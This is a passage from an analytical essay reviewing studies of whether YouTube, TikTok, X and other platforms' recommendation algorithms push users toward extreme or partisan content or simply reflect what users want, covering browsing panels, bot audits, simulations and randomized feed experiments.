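The result supports the prior-demand claim, because people picked partisan sources from a page that hardly favoured them. But Google Search is a poor stand-in for YouTube or TikTok, which tailor what they show to each user's past behaviour. David Lazer, one of the researchers, told Stening that Google could plausibly put people's favourite news sites first, and that "people might be happier that way", but that it doesn't. Social media feeds also show people material they didn't search for.

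The figures for all the sites people visited have a further problem. Robertson and colleagues treat these visits as users' own choices, but they include visits that began with a link on Facebook or Twitter. Some of the partisanship that they attribute to choice could be the work of a recommender somewhere else. Katherine Ognyanova, another of the researchers, rejected the idea that the study clears the company. "This doesn't let platforms like Google off the hook," she said in Rutgers' *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?*

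### A small share of people

In their *Nature* review, Budak and colleagues conclude from studies like these that false and extremist content is a small part of what most people see, and that a narrow fringe consumes most of it. They cite an estimate that fake news sites make up 0.1% of the media Americans consume, including television. Americans guess that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation.

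The concentration turns up on several platforms and for several kinds of content. The figures for YouTube channels come from Chen and colleagues, and the rest from Budak and colleagues:

| Content | Period | Share of people | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist YouTube channels | July–December 2020 | 0.6% | 80% of watch time |
| Alternative YouTube channels | July–December 2020 | 1.7% | 80% of watch time |
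| Vaccine-sceptical content | 2016–2019 | under 1% | 85% of consumption |
| Links to dubious sites on Twitter | 2016 election | 1% | 80% of exposure |
| Tweets from Russian influence accounts | 2016 election | 1% | 70% of exposure |

The review's figure for extremist YouTube channels, 6.3% of users, seems too high, since only 6% of Chen's participants watched any extremist video. The 0.6% in the table is only about seven of 1,181 people, which makes it hard to learn much about the heaviest viewers. The sample may also miss the people who matter most, because only 97 of the 1,000 people whom the researchers had recruited for their high resentment installed the extension.

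Viewing of mainstream news channels is also concentrated. In Chen's data, 3.8% of participants accounted for 80% of views of these channels, so concentration alone doesn't show that a channel appeals only to a fringe. Some of the concentration in extremist viewing probably arises because a few people watch far more YouTube than everyone else. The typical heavy viewer of extremist channels spent 16 hours a week on the site, compared with 12 minutes for the typical participant.

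Most people see very little extreme content. Budak and colleagues note that the effects of media on attitudes tend to fade quickly, so a person who sees one extreme video a year is unlikely to change much. By the same reasoning, the danger is greatest for people who see such videos every day.

A small share of a huge audience can be many people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues estimate that about 335,000 Americans watched far-right videos on YouTube in the average month from 2016 to 2019, counting only desktop viewing. If recommendations led 1% of 200 million users to an extremist channel for the first time, that would be two million people. Most would presumably click away, but a violent movement doesn't need many recruits.

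The review is also not an independent check on the YouTube studies. Brendan Nyhan co-wrote both the review and Chen's paper, and David Rothschild and Duncan Watts co-wrote both the review and Hosseinmardi's. This overlap is no reason to distrust the data, but it means the three papers are not the work of three separate teams reaching the same conclusion.

### Panels that follow opinions as well

Browsing records are more useful when researchers also survey the same people at the start and end of the period the records cover. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies*, surveyed 1,100 American adults in August 2021 and August 2022 and collected their YouTube histories for the year in between. The surveys asked whether people would support illegal or violent action on behalf of their views on issues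 such as abortion and immigration. After dropping people who had watched fewer than 50 videos, the researchers compared 52 participants whose answers had become much more extreme with 286 whose answers had changed less.

The videos the 52 watched contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. Over the year, though, both kinds of language became less common in what they watched, while angry language became more common in what the other group watched. This fits poorly with the theory that people become extreme by watching increasingly angry videos.

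Chandio and Nithyanand also found that the channels the 52 favoured used about 40% more angry language than other channels. This may be mostly because news is angrier than entertainment. News channels, including CNN, MSNBC and Fox, made up 70% of the favoured channels and 34% of the others, which included *The Kelly Clarkson Show*.

To find out whether supply or demand came first, they tested whether the language of newly published videos helped to predict the language of what people watched a few days later, and vice versa. For the group that became more extreme, publishing predicted viewing on three of six measures, while viewing predicted publishing only on anger. They read this as a sign that producers mostly lead their audiences. That would count against the demand-side reply, but the evidence is weak. For each measure, they reported the time lag that gave the strongest result, which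 makes chance findings more likely, and events such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine could have changed both publishing and viewing. They acknowledge that the test can't establish cause, and they had no record of what YouTube recommended.

Li, Bond and colleagues, including the communication scholar R. Kelly Garrett, looked for harm instead in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*. The study was published in September 2026 but used data from two much earlier panels. One ran from September to November 2020, around the presidential election, and the other from December 2020 to June 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers had tracking data for 624 people in the election panel and 1,010 in the pandemic panel. Unlike Nielsen's desktop data, these included phones and apps.

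Before each round of the survey, the researchers picked true and false claims from stories that had recently done well on social media and asked participants to judge them. They scored people from 0 to 1 on how well they could tell the two apart, where 0.5 was equivalent to guessing. The average was around 0.75. Time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram, as recorded by the tracking software, had no statistically significant relationship with the score, even among people who called a platform their most important source of news. People who said they used YouTube more did very slightly better, but this difference did not appear in the tracking data.

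These results are evidence against a large, general effect of social media on people's grasp of the facts, but they have little bearing on demand. If false stories rarely change anyone's mind, the researchers would have found no effect whether people searched for those stories or a recommender supplied them. Total time on a platform also doesn't distinguish a user who watches cooking videos from one who watches conspiracy theories. Li and colleagues point out that a small number of people consume much of the false information online, and that social media might affect those people differently.

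## Bot audits and simulations that try to separate the algorithm from the user

Browsing records can't fully separate the effects of YouTube's recommendations from the tastes users bring to the site. In a bot audit, researchers instead set up automated accounts, program each account's preferences, and record what the platform recommends to it.

For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran 100,000 bots. Each bot watched 100 political videos for 30 seconds each, all from one of five categories ranging from very left to very right. It then opened another political video and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times, much as YouTube's autoplay would.

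Very-right videos made up a 37% larger share of what the very-right bots were shown at the end of the trail than at the start, while the very-left bots showed no such growth. Bots of every kind also got more recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had classed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. These channels rose from 1.2% of recommendations at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then fell somewhat. About 36% of all the bots, and 32% of the centrist ones, came across at least one such channel. The list of these channels is broad, though, and includes socialists and religious conservatives as well as QAnon and white nationalists.

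There was less sign of videos becoming steadily more extreme. For the very-right bots, the average slant went from +0.77 to +0.79 on a scale from −1 to +1. But that average covers only the very-right videos they watched, which all score at least +0.6 by definition, so it had little room to change. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, had reported "increasingly radical content", but the published version reports no meaningful increase in ideological extremity.

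Some results are hard to attribute to the tastes the bots were imitating. When centrist bots opened the homepage, the first video was right or very right 44% of the time and centrist only 30% of the time. Bots that had watched equal amounts of very-left and very-right video also got recommendations that leaned heavily to the right.

Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their bots always followed the recommendations. Real people don't always follow them, and the Nielsen browsing records showed no drift towards the far right, even in the longest sessions.

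### The amplification paradox

In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) use a computer simulation to try to explain why YouTube's algorithm doesn't drive people to watch extreme videos if it favours them.

The model has 600 users, lined up from left to right, and 600 videos: 75 far left, 125 left, 200 centre, 125 right and 75 far right. Users get more value, or utility, from videos close to their own politics, and only a few people at each end of the line get much from the far-left or far-right ones.

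The recommender has no access to these utilities, only to a record of who has watched what. To score a video for a user, it finds the ten people with the most similar viewing histories and checks how many of them watched it, giving more weight to the closest matches. In symbols, the score of video *i* for user *u* is

score(*u*, *i*) = Σₖ sim(*u*, *k*) · *w*(*k*, *i*) / Σₖ sim(*u*, *k*)

where *k* runs over the ten people, sim measures how similar two histories are, and *w*(*k*, *i*) is 1 if person *k* has watched the video and 0 if not. If all ten were equally similar and four had watched the video, it would score 0.4.

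Before either simulation, all 600 users build up a viewing record by following their preferences. The researchers then erase one user's history and give her a single video to start with. In each round, she sees 20 new videos and picks one. In one simulation she picks at random, roughly like an audit bot. In the other, her chance of picking a video is proportional to its utility to her.

Their baseline without a recommender is what a person would watch if she could choose from the whole catalog according to her tastes. Her baseline for far-right videos is the total utility she would get from all of them, divided by the total utility she would get from everything in the catalog. The recommender amplifies a topic for her if the topic's share of what she watches is higher than her baseline for it.

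Suppose a centrist values each centrist video ten times as much as each far-right one, and the catalog has 200 centrist and 75 far-right videos. If she chose from the whole catalog in proportion to those values, her baseline chance of watching a far-right video would be 75 ÷ (2,000 + 75), or 3.6%. The recommender shows her 17 centrist videos and three far-right ones. If she picks from these at random, the chance is 15%. If she follows her preferences, it is 3 ÷ (170 + 3), or 1.7%. An audit using random choice would find that the recommender raised far-right viewing to about four times the baseline, while a study of her actual viewing would find that it cut it by about half.

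The simulation gave similar results. When users chose videos at random, they saw more and more far-left and far-right videos wherever they started. For those who started with a far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When preferences guided their choices, users who started in the centre rarely saw or picked extreme videos, and no group watched more of them than its baseline. The model includes only how many people like each topic, not anger or ideology, so the same could happen with a non-political topic such as Japanese carpentry.

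Horta Ribeiro accepts the bot findings, and told Tech Policy Press in *New Study Suggests Rightwing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm* that following the "algorithmic rabbit hole" does lead to more extreme recommendations. But he objects that we can learn little about radicalization from audits unless they model how people respond.

I think the objection is right, but the model has problems of its own.

 

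The baseline assumes that people without a recommender could effortlessly find and choose any video in the catalog. Viewer 8 in the earlier example would never have searched for the extreme channel, but the model would include it in her baseline. A recommender can therefore be counted as reducing people's viewing of niche videos even when they would never have found those videos without it.

The model's recommender also gives its most extreme users less extreme material than they want. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that this is why such people rely on subscriptions and outside links. Munger and Phillips described nearly the opposite, a recommender good at matching unusual tastes with obscure channels. YouTube's software is far more sophisticated than the model's poll of ten similar users, so it may well be better at this.

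Most importantly for Russell's argument, the model keeps users' utilities fixed. A simulated user can watch a hundred far-right videos without coming to like them any more or less, so the model cannot be used to test whether recommendations change tastes. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) calls the assumption of fixed preferences a strong one that often fails. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe their paper as something like an "existence proof". It shows that a simple model can reconcile the audits with the browsing records, but leaves changing tastes to later work.

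### Bots that copy real people

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) gave their bots real people's viewing histories. Horta Ribeiro and West also worked on this study, so it is not an independent check on their model.

The histories came from a Nielsen panel of 87,988 American desktop users and covered October 2021 to December 2022. The researchers took sequences of 120 videos from people who had watched at least 140, then selected 125 of those sequences, which they call "focal users". Thirty-two were centrist and 93 contained varying amounts of far-right video. Far-right histories made up only 1.12% of all sequences, so the researchers deliberately over-represented them. Even so, the 93 sequences came from at most 90 people.

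For each focal user, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the first 60 videos, which gave the recommender the same evidence about all four. One bot, the control, then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others stopped copying the person and followed a rule for 60 videos:

- The "up next" bot took the top recommendation in the sidebar.
- The "random sidebar" bot picked from the top 30 sidebar recommendations.
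- The "random homepage" bot picked from the top 15 videos on the homepage.

The researchers gave each video a partisanship score based on its channel, with zero as the average and higher scores meaning further right. They defined a user's preference as the control bot's score minus the rule-following bot's score. If the control bot averaged 0.15 and the "up next" bot averaged 0.10, the user's preference would be 0.05.

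The rule-following bots generally watched less partisan videos than the people they had been copying. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. A regression put it at these levels, before adding the effects of what each person had watched in the first 60 videos:

| Bot's rule | Gap | Gap in standard deviations of the partisanship score |
|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.36 |
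| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 | 0.59 |

Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by another 0.002 or 0.003, so 20 of them would add about 0.04 to 0.06. The gap neither grew nor shrank as the bots watched more, which is evidence against a gradual slide to the extremes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found similar results for far-left viewers, and for the heaviest far-right viewers when the bots also subscribed to the three channels those viewers watched most.

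In a second experiment, bots copied a far-right viewer and then switched to a centrist's videos. After 30 far-right videos, the bots had to watch roughly 30 centrist ones before their sidebar recommendations looked like any other centrist's. This "forgetting time" was the same after 120 far-right videos. The homepage took longer to change and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones. In Reissman and Gardiner's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People*, Hosseinmardi attributes this difference to the homepage depending more on a person's tastes and the sidebar more on the current video. The results are reassuring for someone who has lost interest in the far right, although 30 videos is a lot to watch before the sidebar adjusts.

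### What the gap measures

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that the recommender, if anything, moderates their viewing. This is good evidence that YouTube wasn't pushing far-right viewers further than they chose to go, although "preference" has a broader meaning here than it seems to.

The control bot reproduces what a person watched on YouTube with recommendations, and nobody in the experiment used YouTube without them. The experiment therefore compares a person using the recommender with the recommender running on its own, but the counterfactual claim is about what the person would do without recommendations.

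Suppose YouTube recommends 30 videos beside each one a man watches, and three of the 30 are always far-right. He always clicks one of those three. A bot that picks at random from the same list gets a far-right video only 10% of the time. The method attributes the difference to the man's preference, and he clearly has one. But every far-right video he watched came from a recommendation, and he might have watched far fewer if YouTube hadn't recommended any.

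The gap is whatever remains after subtracting the bot's viewing from the person's. It includes videos the person found through searches, subscriptions and links, and it also reflects any taste that earlier recommendations helped create. Hosseinmardi calls the gap an "intrinsic preference", but a history of 60 videos can't show where a preference came from, and neither can the subscriptions in Chen's study.

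The same problem affects the study's finding about bursts of far-right viewing. People who had just watched several far-right videos close together went on to watch more partisan material than bots with the same history. The researchers infer that a burst reflects a change in the person's tastes rather than an overreaction by the recommender. That seems plausible, but it doesn't explain what changed the person's tastes.

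Hosseinmardi and colleagues say their results apply only to the period since YouTube changed its recommender in 2019, because nobody outside the company can recreate the old system. YouTube said the changes had cut watch time of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50% to 70%. If that figure is even roughly right, it is a problem for the demand-side reply, because a change in recommendations greatly reduced how much of this material people watched on YouTube, though some of them may have watched it elsewhere instead.

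The bots also squeezed months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected what YouTube recommended.

### The choice of baseline

Haroon's results and Hosseinmardi's can both be true. A trail of recommendations can become more partisan than it was at the start while remaining less partisan than what a committed viewer would pick. Whether a recommender amplifies something depends on the baseline, as an invented case shows. Suppose that 10% of the videos a site recommends to one man are extreme:

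| Baseline | Extreme share under the baseline | Verdict on the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| A random draw from the whole site | 1% | Amplifies tenfold |
| His recommendations at the start of the session | 8% | Amplifies slightly |
| A chronological feed | 15% | Reduces by a third |
| What he watched last month | 30% | Reduces by two-thirds |

None of these baselines is correct for every purpose. A chronological feed is a sensible comparison for deciding whether to ban ranking. A user's own history is more useful for finding out whether a site shows them more of something than they have been choosing, but it will hide the recommender's influence if the recommender produced that history.

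*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues, 2025) compares recommendations with users' histories. The researchers combined film ratings and fan-fiction "likes" with content warnings, such as those for gore and sexual abuse, then tested several recommendation methods on 1,000 users from each dataset. The personalized methods amplified the warnings least, and recommended fewer items with warnings than users had in their histories. The method that amplified warnings most was recommending the highest-rated films to everyone in the film data, and recommending stories at random in the fan-fiction data.

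Turning off personalization can therefore expose people to more unpleasant material, because the recommendations no longer reflect who dislikes it. But the personalized methods here were not very accurate. Only about two in every thousand of their top film picks were films the user had rated highly and the researchers had held back for testing. A commercial recommender might behave differently.

Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand warn in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* that many other choices in an audit also affect what researchers can infer. For example, Haroon's bots were logged out and watched only political videos during training, while Hosseinmardi's were logged in and watched the mix of videos that real people watch.

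### TikTok before the 2024 election

Two audits published in 2026 found political skews that users' own tastes do not easily explain. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) studied TikTok's For You page, where users have less control over what comes next than they do on YouTube. Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that this made it a "uniquely clean setting" for separating the algorithm from people's choices (*TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*).

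The team completed 323 week-long runs between April and November 2024, using phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Some accounts watched up to 400 videos from Democratic channels, and others watched up to 400 from Republican channels of similar popularity. The accounts then spent six days on the For You page. Three language models classified the politics of the recommended videos from their transcripts, which were available for about a quarter of the videos.

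Both kinds of account mostly got videos that favoured their own side. But the Republican accounts got about 11.5% more material from their own side than the Democratic accounts, and the Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Truthout wrongly reported that the Democratic accounts saw more Republican posts than Democratic ones.

The difference came mainly from videos attacking the party an account supported. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos at 5.8%. Praise for the other party was rare on both sides. Rahwan said that TikTok "was giving one side more of what the other side says about them".

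Personal demand can't easily explain this, because the researchers had given the accounts mirror-image tastes. Other people's demand still could, since a recommender might show anti-Democratic videos more widely if they were more popular with TikTok's users in general. The researchers built 48 models of what TikTok would recommend if it relied on public measures such as likes, comments, plays and follower counts, and the real tilt was much larger than predicted. But they could not see private measures, such as how long people spent on each video, and they say they cannot tell whether the cause was TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

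The starting videos may also have affected the results. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones tended to belong to independent creators. TikTok's software might have treated one group as people who like politicians and the other as people who like political entertainers.

TikTok objected that an "artificial experiment with fake accounts does not reflect how people actually use TikTok", and said that users can shape their feeds with more than a dozen tools. The company has an interest in saying so, but its objection has merit. During the six days of recommendations, the accounts watched each video for up to ten seconds, regardless of its content. A real Democrat might swipe past an attack on Kamala Harris in one second, and the amplification-paradox model shows how much such choices can matter. But the objection doesn't explain the tilt, because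 both sets of accounts were fake and watched recommended videos by the same rule, and TikTok still treated them differently.

### X after the election

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, tried to make the bots behave more like people. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US election, to 28 November. Each account had one of 14 personas, with an age, gender, location, race, education and political outlook based on census and survey data. For each post, they used the language model GPT-4o to predict whether a person with that persona would like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

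Every account used both of X's feeds, the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed. The researchers could therefore compare what the same account saw in each:

| Type of post | Share of the chronological feed | Change in the ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | +32.3% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% (not statistically significant) |

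These are relative changes, so toxic posts went from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%.

Ranking increased right-leaning posts by 22.3% for left-leaning accounts and by 24.5% for right-leaning ones. Left-leaning accounts did not get more left-leaning posts, although they should have if X had simply been giving each account more of what it liked. Right-leaning accounts got 17% fewer left-leaning posts. Only left-leaning accounts saw more toxic posts in the ranked feed, an increase of 80.3%.

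Demand in a looser sense might explain some of this. Donald Trump had just won the election, and right-leaning posts may have been unusually popular among users generally. Left-leaning agents may also have opened the replies to posts that conflicted with their assigned politics, which X could have counted as interest.

The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. The ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison combines the effect of ranking with the effect of a wider choice of posts. The agents also chose whom to follow from accounts X suggested. If those suggestions leaned to the right, the chronological feed did too, and the figures understate X's total influence.

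Morosini and colleagues also changed the age, gender or location that some accounts presented to X while keeping the persona's instructions the same. These changes made little difference on average, although the effects seemed to vary between personas. All the accounts were new, and X may treat long-standing users differently. GPT-4o may also simulate a conservative retiree's social media use inaccurately, which is one reason to look at the randomized experiment that changed real people's X feeds.

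## Experiments that switch feed algorithms off or on

Randomized experiments on real users measure how people respond to different feeds, whereas bot audits show only what a platform recommends. Researchers assign people to feeds at random, so the groups should be alike at the start, and any later difference too large to be chance should come from the feeds.

Most of these experiments switch off ranking for people who have used a ranked feed for a long time. This can show how the ranking affects them now, but not what they would be like if they had never had it.

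### Random posts for two million people

In the largest of these experiments, an Indian app stopped personalizing the feeds of 2 million people. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, calls the app TipTop to conceal its identity. It resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. From February 2023 until the end of the year, 1% of them got randomly chosen posts, while another 6 million kept their usual feeds. Both groups were picked at random and didn't know about the experiment.

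TipTop's recommender stores each user's tastes as a list of numbers learned from past behaviour. It stores a similar list for every post and recommends the posts whose numbers fit the user's. For the treated users, the company replaced the learned numbers with random ones close to the average, and drew new ones each day. A man whose past behaviour had suggested that he liked attacks on Muslims now got posts chosen without regard to that taste.

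TipTop suits this test because its users rarely follow each other. On Facebook, even a chronological feed consists of posts from friends and pages the user picked, so switching off the ranking doesn't remove the influence of past choices. TipTop's random feed removes much more of that influence.

Kalra analysed the first month for 231,814 people who used the app in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. A post counted as toxic if it scored above 0.2 out of 1 on Perspective, Google software that estimates how likely a comment is to make people leave a discussion. Kalra's main concern was hatred of India's Muslim minority, but the toxic category is much wider. It includes a post accusing a Muslim shopkeeper of making tea with urine and another joking that 80% of the population just wants cheap onions and tomatoes.

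The random feed cut the average user's time on the app by 35%, from about 7.1 hours a month to 4.6. It cut the number of toxic posts they viewed by 27%, from 19 to 14. These averages hide large differences between users, whom Kalra divided into fifths according to how much of their December viewing was toxic:

| Monthly average per user | Lightest fifth, usual feed | Lightest fifth, random feed | Heaviest fifth, usual feed | Heaviest fifth, random feed |
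|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed | 9.6 | 12.9 | 37.6 | 19.0 |
| All posts viewed | 227 | 228 | 329 | 252 |
| Toxic share of posts viewed | 5.0% | 6.1% | 10.8% | 7.8% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

The random feed moved everyone's exposure to toxic posts towards the average. The heaviest viewers of these posts saw 49% fewer of them, and the lightest viewers saw about a third more. Personalization had been limiting the lightest viewers' exposure, much as it kept unpleasant films away from people who disliked them in the tests by Kovacs and colleagues.

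The average TipTop user shared 20% fewer toxic posts under the random feed, a smaller drop than the 27% fall in toxic posts viewed. Sharing on TipTop usually means forwarding a post on WhatsApp. People shared an average of 4.7% of the toxic posts they saw under the random feed, compared with 4.0% under the usual feed, even though they shared a smaller proportion of posts overall. This is good evidence that they wanted the toxic posts.

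Kalra takes the higher rate as a sign that people sought out toxic posts, but there may be a simpler explanation. If someone forwards one toxic post a week to his friends and the number he sees falls from ten to five, he can still easily find one to forward. His sharing rate then doubles, though he has made no extra effort and wants toxic posts no more than before. Treated users did search more, but searches produced only about 0.01% of the posts viewed, so they cannot account for much.

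### The 0.16 elasticity

To estimate how far the feed influences what people share, Kalra uses a model in which

*s* = *q*^θ · *p*^(1−θ)

Here *s* is the toxic share of what a user forwards, *q* is the toxic share of the feed, and *p* is the toxic share that would match the user's own taste. The number θ measures the feed's influence on a scale from 0, where only taste matters, to 1, where users forward toxic posts in proportion to what they see.

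Kalra estimates the elasticity θ at 0.16, meaning that a 1% cut in the toxic share of the feed cuts the toxic share of what people forward by 0.16%. Halving the toxic share of the feed would cut the toxic share of what people forward by only about 10%, since 0.5 to the power of 0.16 is about 0.9.

The 0.16 is well below the ratio of about 0.7 between the 20% fall in toxic sharing and the 27% fall in toxic viewing because it concerns only the mix of what people forwarded. The 20% also includes the effect of some people using the app less and so forwarding less of everything. People who receive these messages would presumably care more about the number of toxic ones than about the mix.

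The estimate also rests on an assumption that favours the demand side. Nobody can observe *p* directly, so Kalra assumes that TipTop had matched each user's feed to her taste before the experiment began. A recommender that maximized engagement would do this in the model, where tastes never change. But if months of recommendations had drawn a user towards toxic posts, Kalra would be counting the feed's influence as part of her taste, so the estimate cannot show that tastes are independent of the feed. It is also fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.27.

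Kalra also surveyed 8,387 users around the end of the experiment and found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups. The survey was large enough to rule out a gap of five percentage points. But the questions Kalra reports were about redistributing wealth and affirmative action, so the answers are weak evidence of whether anyone had become less hostile to Muslims.

Heavy viewers of toxic posts who got the random feed reported spending more time on other apps, while light viewers did not. The evidence is suggestive (*p* = 0.06, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time). The result fits what happened when Parler went offline and its users moved to similar sites. But participants reported only how long they spent on other apps, not what they watched there, so nobody knows how many of the missing toxic posts they replaced.

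### What the heavy viewers did

Kalra concludes that users' existing tastes mostly drive their behaviour, and several results support this. The users who had watched the most toxic material cut their use of TipTop the most when it stopped tailoring their feeds. They also forwarded a larger proportion of the toxic posts they were still shown. After the change, toxic posts made up 7.8% of what was viewed by the fifth of users who had previously watched the most toxic material, compared with 6.1% for the fifth who had watched the least. These shares would have been equal if the feeds had been perfectly random and everyone had viewed whatever came up, so either people were still choosing what to view or the randomization was incomplete.

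The same experiment is evidence against the counterfactual claim that people would consume as much of this material without the recommender. Without ranking, the heaviest viewers on TipTop saw about half as many toxic posts. They did want this material, but they made little effort to find it on TipTop once the app stopped selecting it for them.

In a February 2026 talk, which the Oxford Internet Institute's *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026) summarizes, Kalra attributed the fall in exposure to toxic posts mainly to heavy viewers using the app less. For the heaviest fifth, lower use explains at most about half of the drop. They viewed 23% fewer posts, which would have meant about nine fewer toxic posts if the share of toxic posts had stayed the same. They saw 19 fewer, so the other ten or so came from the change in that share.

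People may also have left for reasons unrelated to toxicity. The random feed ignored popularity as well as personal taste, and its posts had, on average, less than half as many views as those in the usual feed. Some of the 35% fall in time spent may have happened because the posts were dull.

The results also depend on the threshold for counting a post as toxic. Kalra describes them as consistent across several definitions of toxicity, but with a cut-off of 0.4, the random feed slightly increased the toxic share of what people viewed, from a base of about 0.3%. TipTop's ranking may therefore have promoted mildly toxic posts but not the most toxic ones, though Perspective's scores are too rough to establish this.

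### The Meta experiments of 2020

Before Kalra's study, the best-known experiments on feeds came from a partnership between academics and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Other experiments in the project removed reshared posts or showed people less content from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the lack of effects on political attitudes across these experiments as robust.

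The results count against the idea that the feed's ranking changes Facebook users' politics from week to week. But researchers disagree about what the experiment compared. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The people who kept the ranked feed therefore saw less misinformation than the usual algorithm would have shown them.

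This is a serious problem for anyone who cites the experiment to show that Facebook's normal algorithm reduces misinformation. It matters less for the finding about attitudes, although a milder ranked feed would have made the two groups' experiences more alike and any effect harder to detect.

*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* raises the broader objection that academics in such partnerships rely on the platforms' own classifiers and categories, which makes their findings difficult to replicate. Independent researchers don't have this problem, but they usually can't change a platform's algorithm. They could work around this on X because it let users choose their own feed.

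### Turning X's algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active American users of X in the summer of 2023, several months after Elon Musk bought the company and a year before he endorsed Donald Trump. About 76% of the participants were already using the ranked For You feed, X's default, and 24% were using the chronological Following feed. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. 4,965 people finished the study, and 85% said they had mostly or always complied.

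The design amounts to two experiments. Some of the people who had been using the chronological feed switched to the ranked one, and some of those who had been using the ranked feed switched to the chronological one. Only the first switch had much effect:

| | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, switched to ranked | Started ranked, stayed | Started ranked, switched to chronological |
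|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thinks the investigations into Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The shift was small, but it took only seven weeks. If switching the algorithm off had an equal and opposite effect, it would have moved people by about −0.12. The estimate was +0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

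People's party support and affective polarization (how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other one) did not change in either direction. Someone could come to think that immigration mattered more and that prosecutors were treating Trump unfairly without liking Democrats any less.

The table also shows that, after seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed looked much like those who had used it all along, as one would expect if the algorithm had changed the long-term users' views before the study started. This is only suggestive, because the people who had chosen the chronological feed were also older, whiter and more educated.

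The researchers asked some participants to install an extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their chronological and ranked feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. The ranked feed also had a larger share of posts by political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%) and a smaller share by news organizations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%).

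The drop in news was much larger than the rise in conservative posts, which got most of the press coverage. People may have moved to the right because they saw more conservative activists or because they saw less reporting. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate the two effects.

Other research supports the finding about content. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that, in Twitter data from February 2023, right-leaning accounts appeared in the ranked feed more often than participants' follows would predict, and left-leaning accounts less often. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Huszár and colleagues, which found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content well before Musk owned the company. Morosini's audit found a similar tilt after the 2024 election.

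The conservative tilt could have arisen without anyone at X intending it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promoted the most engaging content, which in this case happened to be conservative. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, which fits his explanation.

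If he is right, the algorithm was reflecting demand, but largely that of other people. A user who had never shown any interest in conservative activists could see their posts because strangers had liked them. This differs from the usual demand-side reply, which is that viewers get what they themselves want.

The change in opinions came mainly from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The sample was too small for a firm conclusion about these groups, but the pattern suggests that the algorithm strengthened sympathies people already had.

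### Follows that outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people followed. Participants who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those who switched away from it kept the accounts they already followed.

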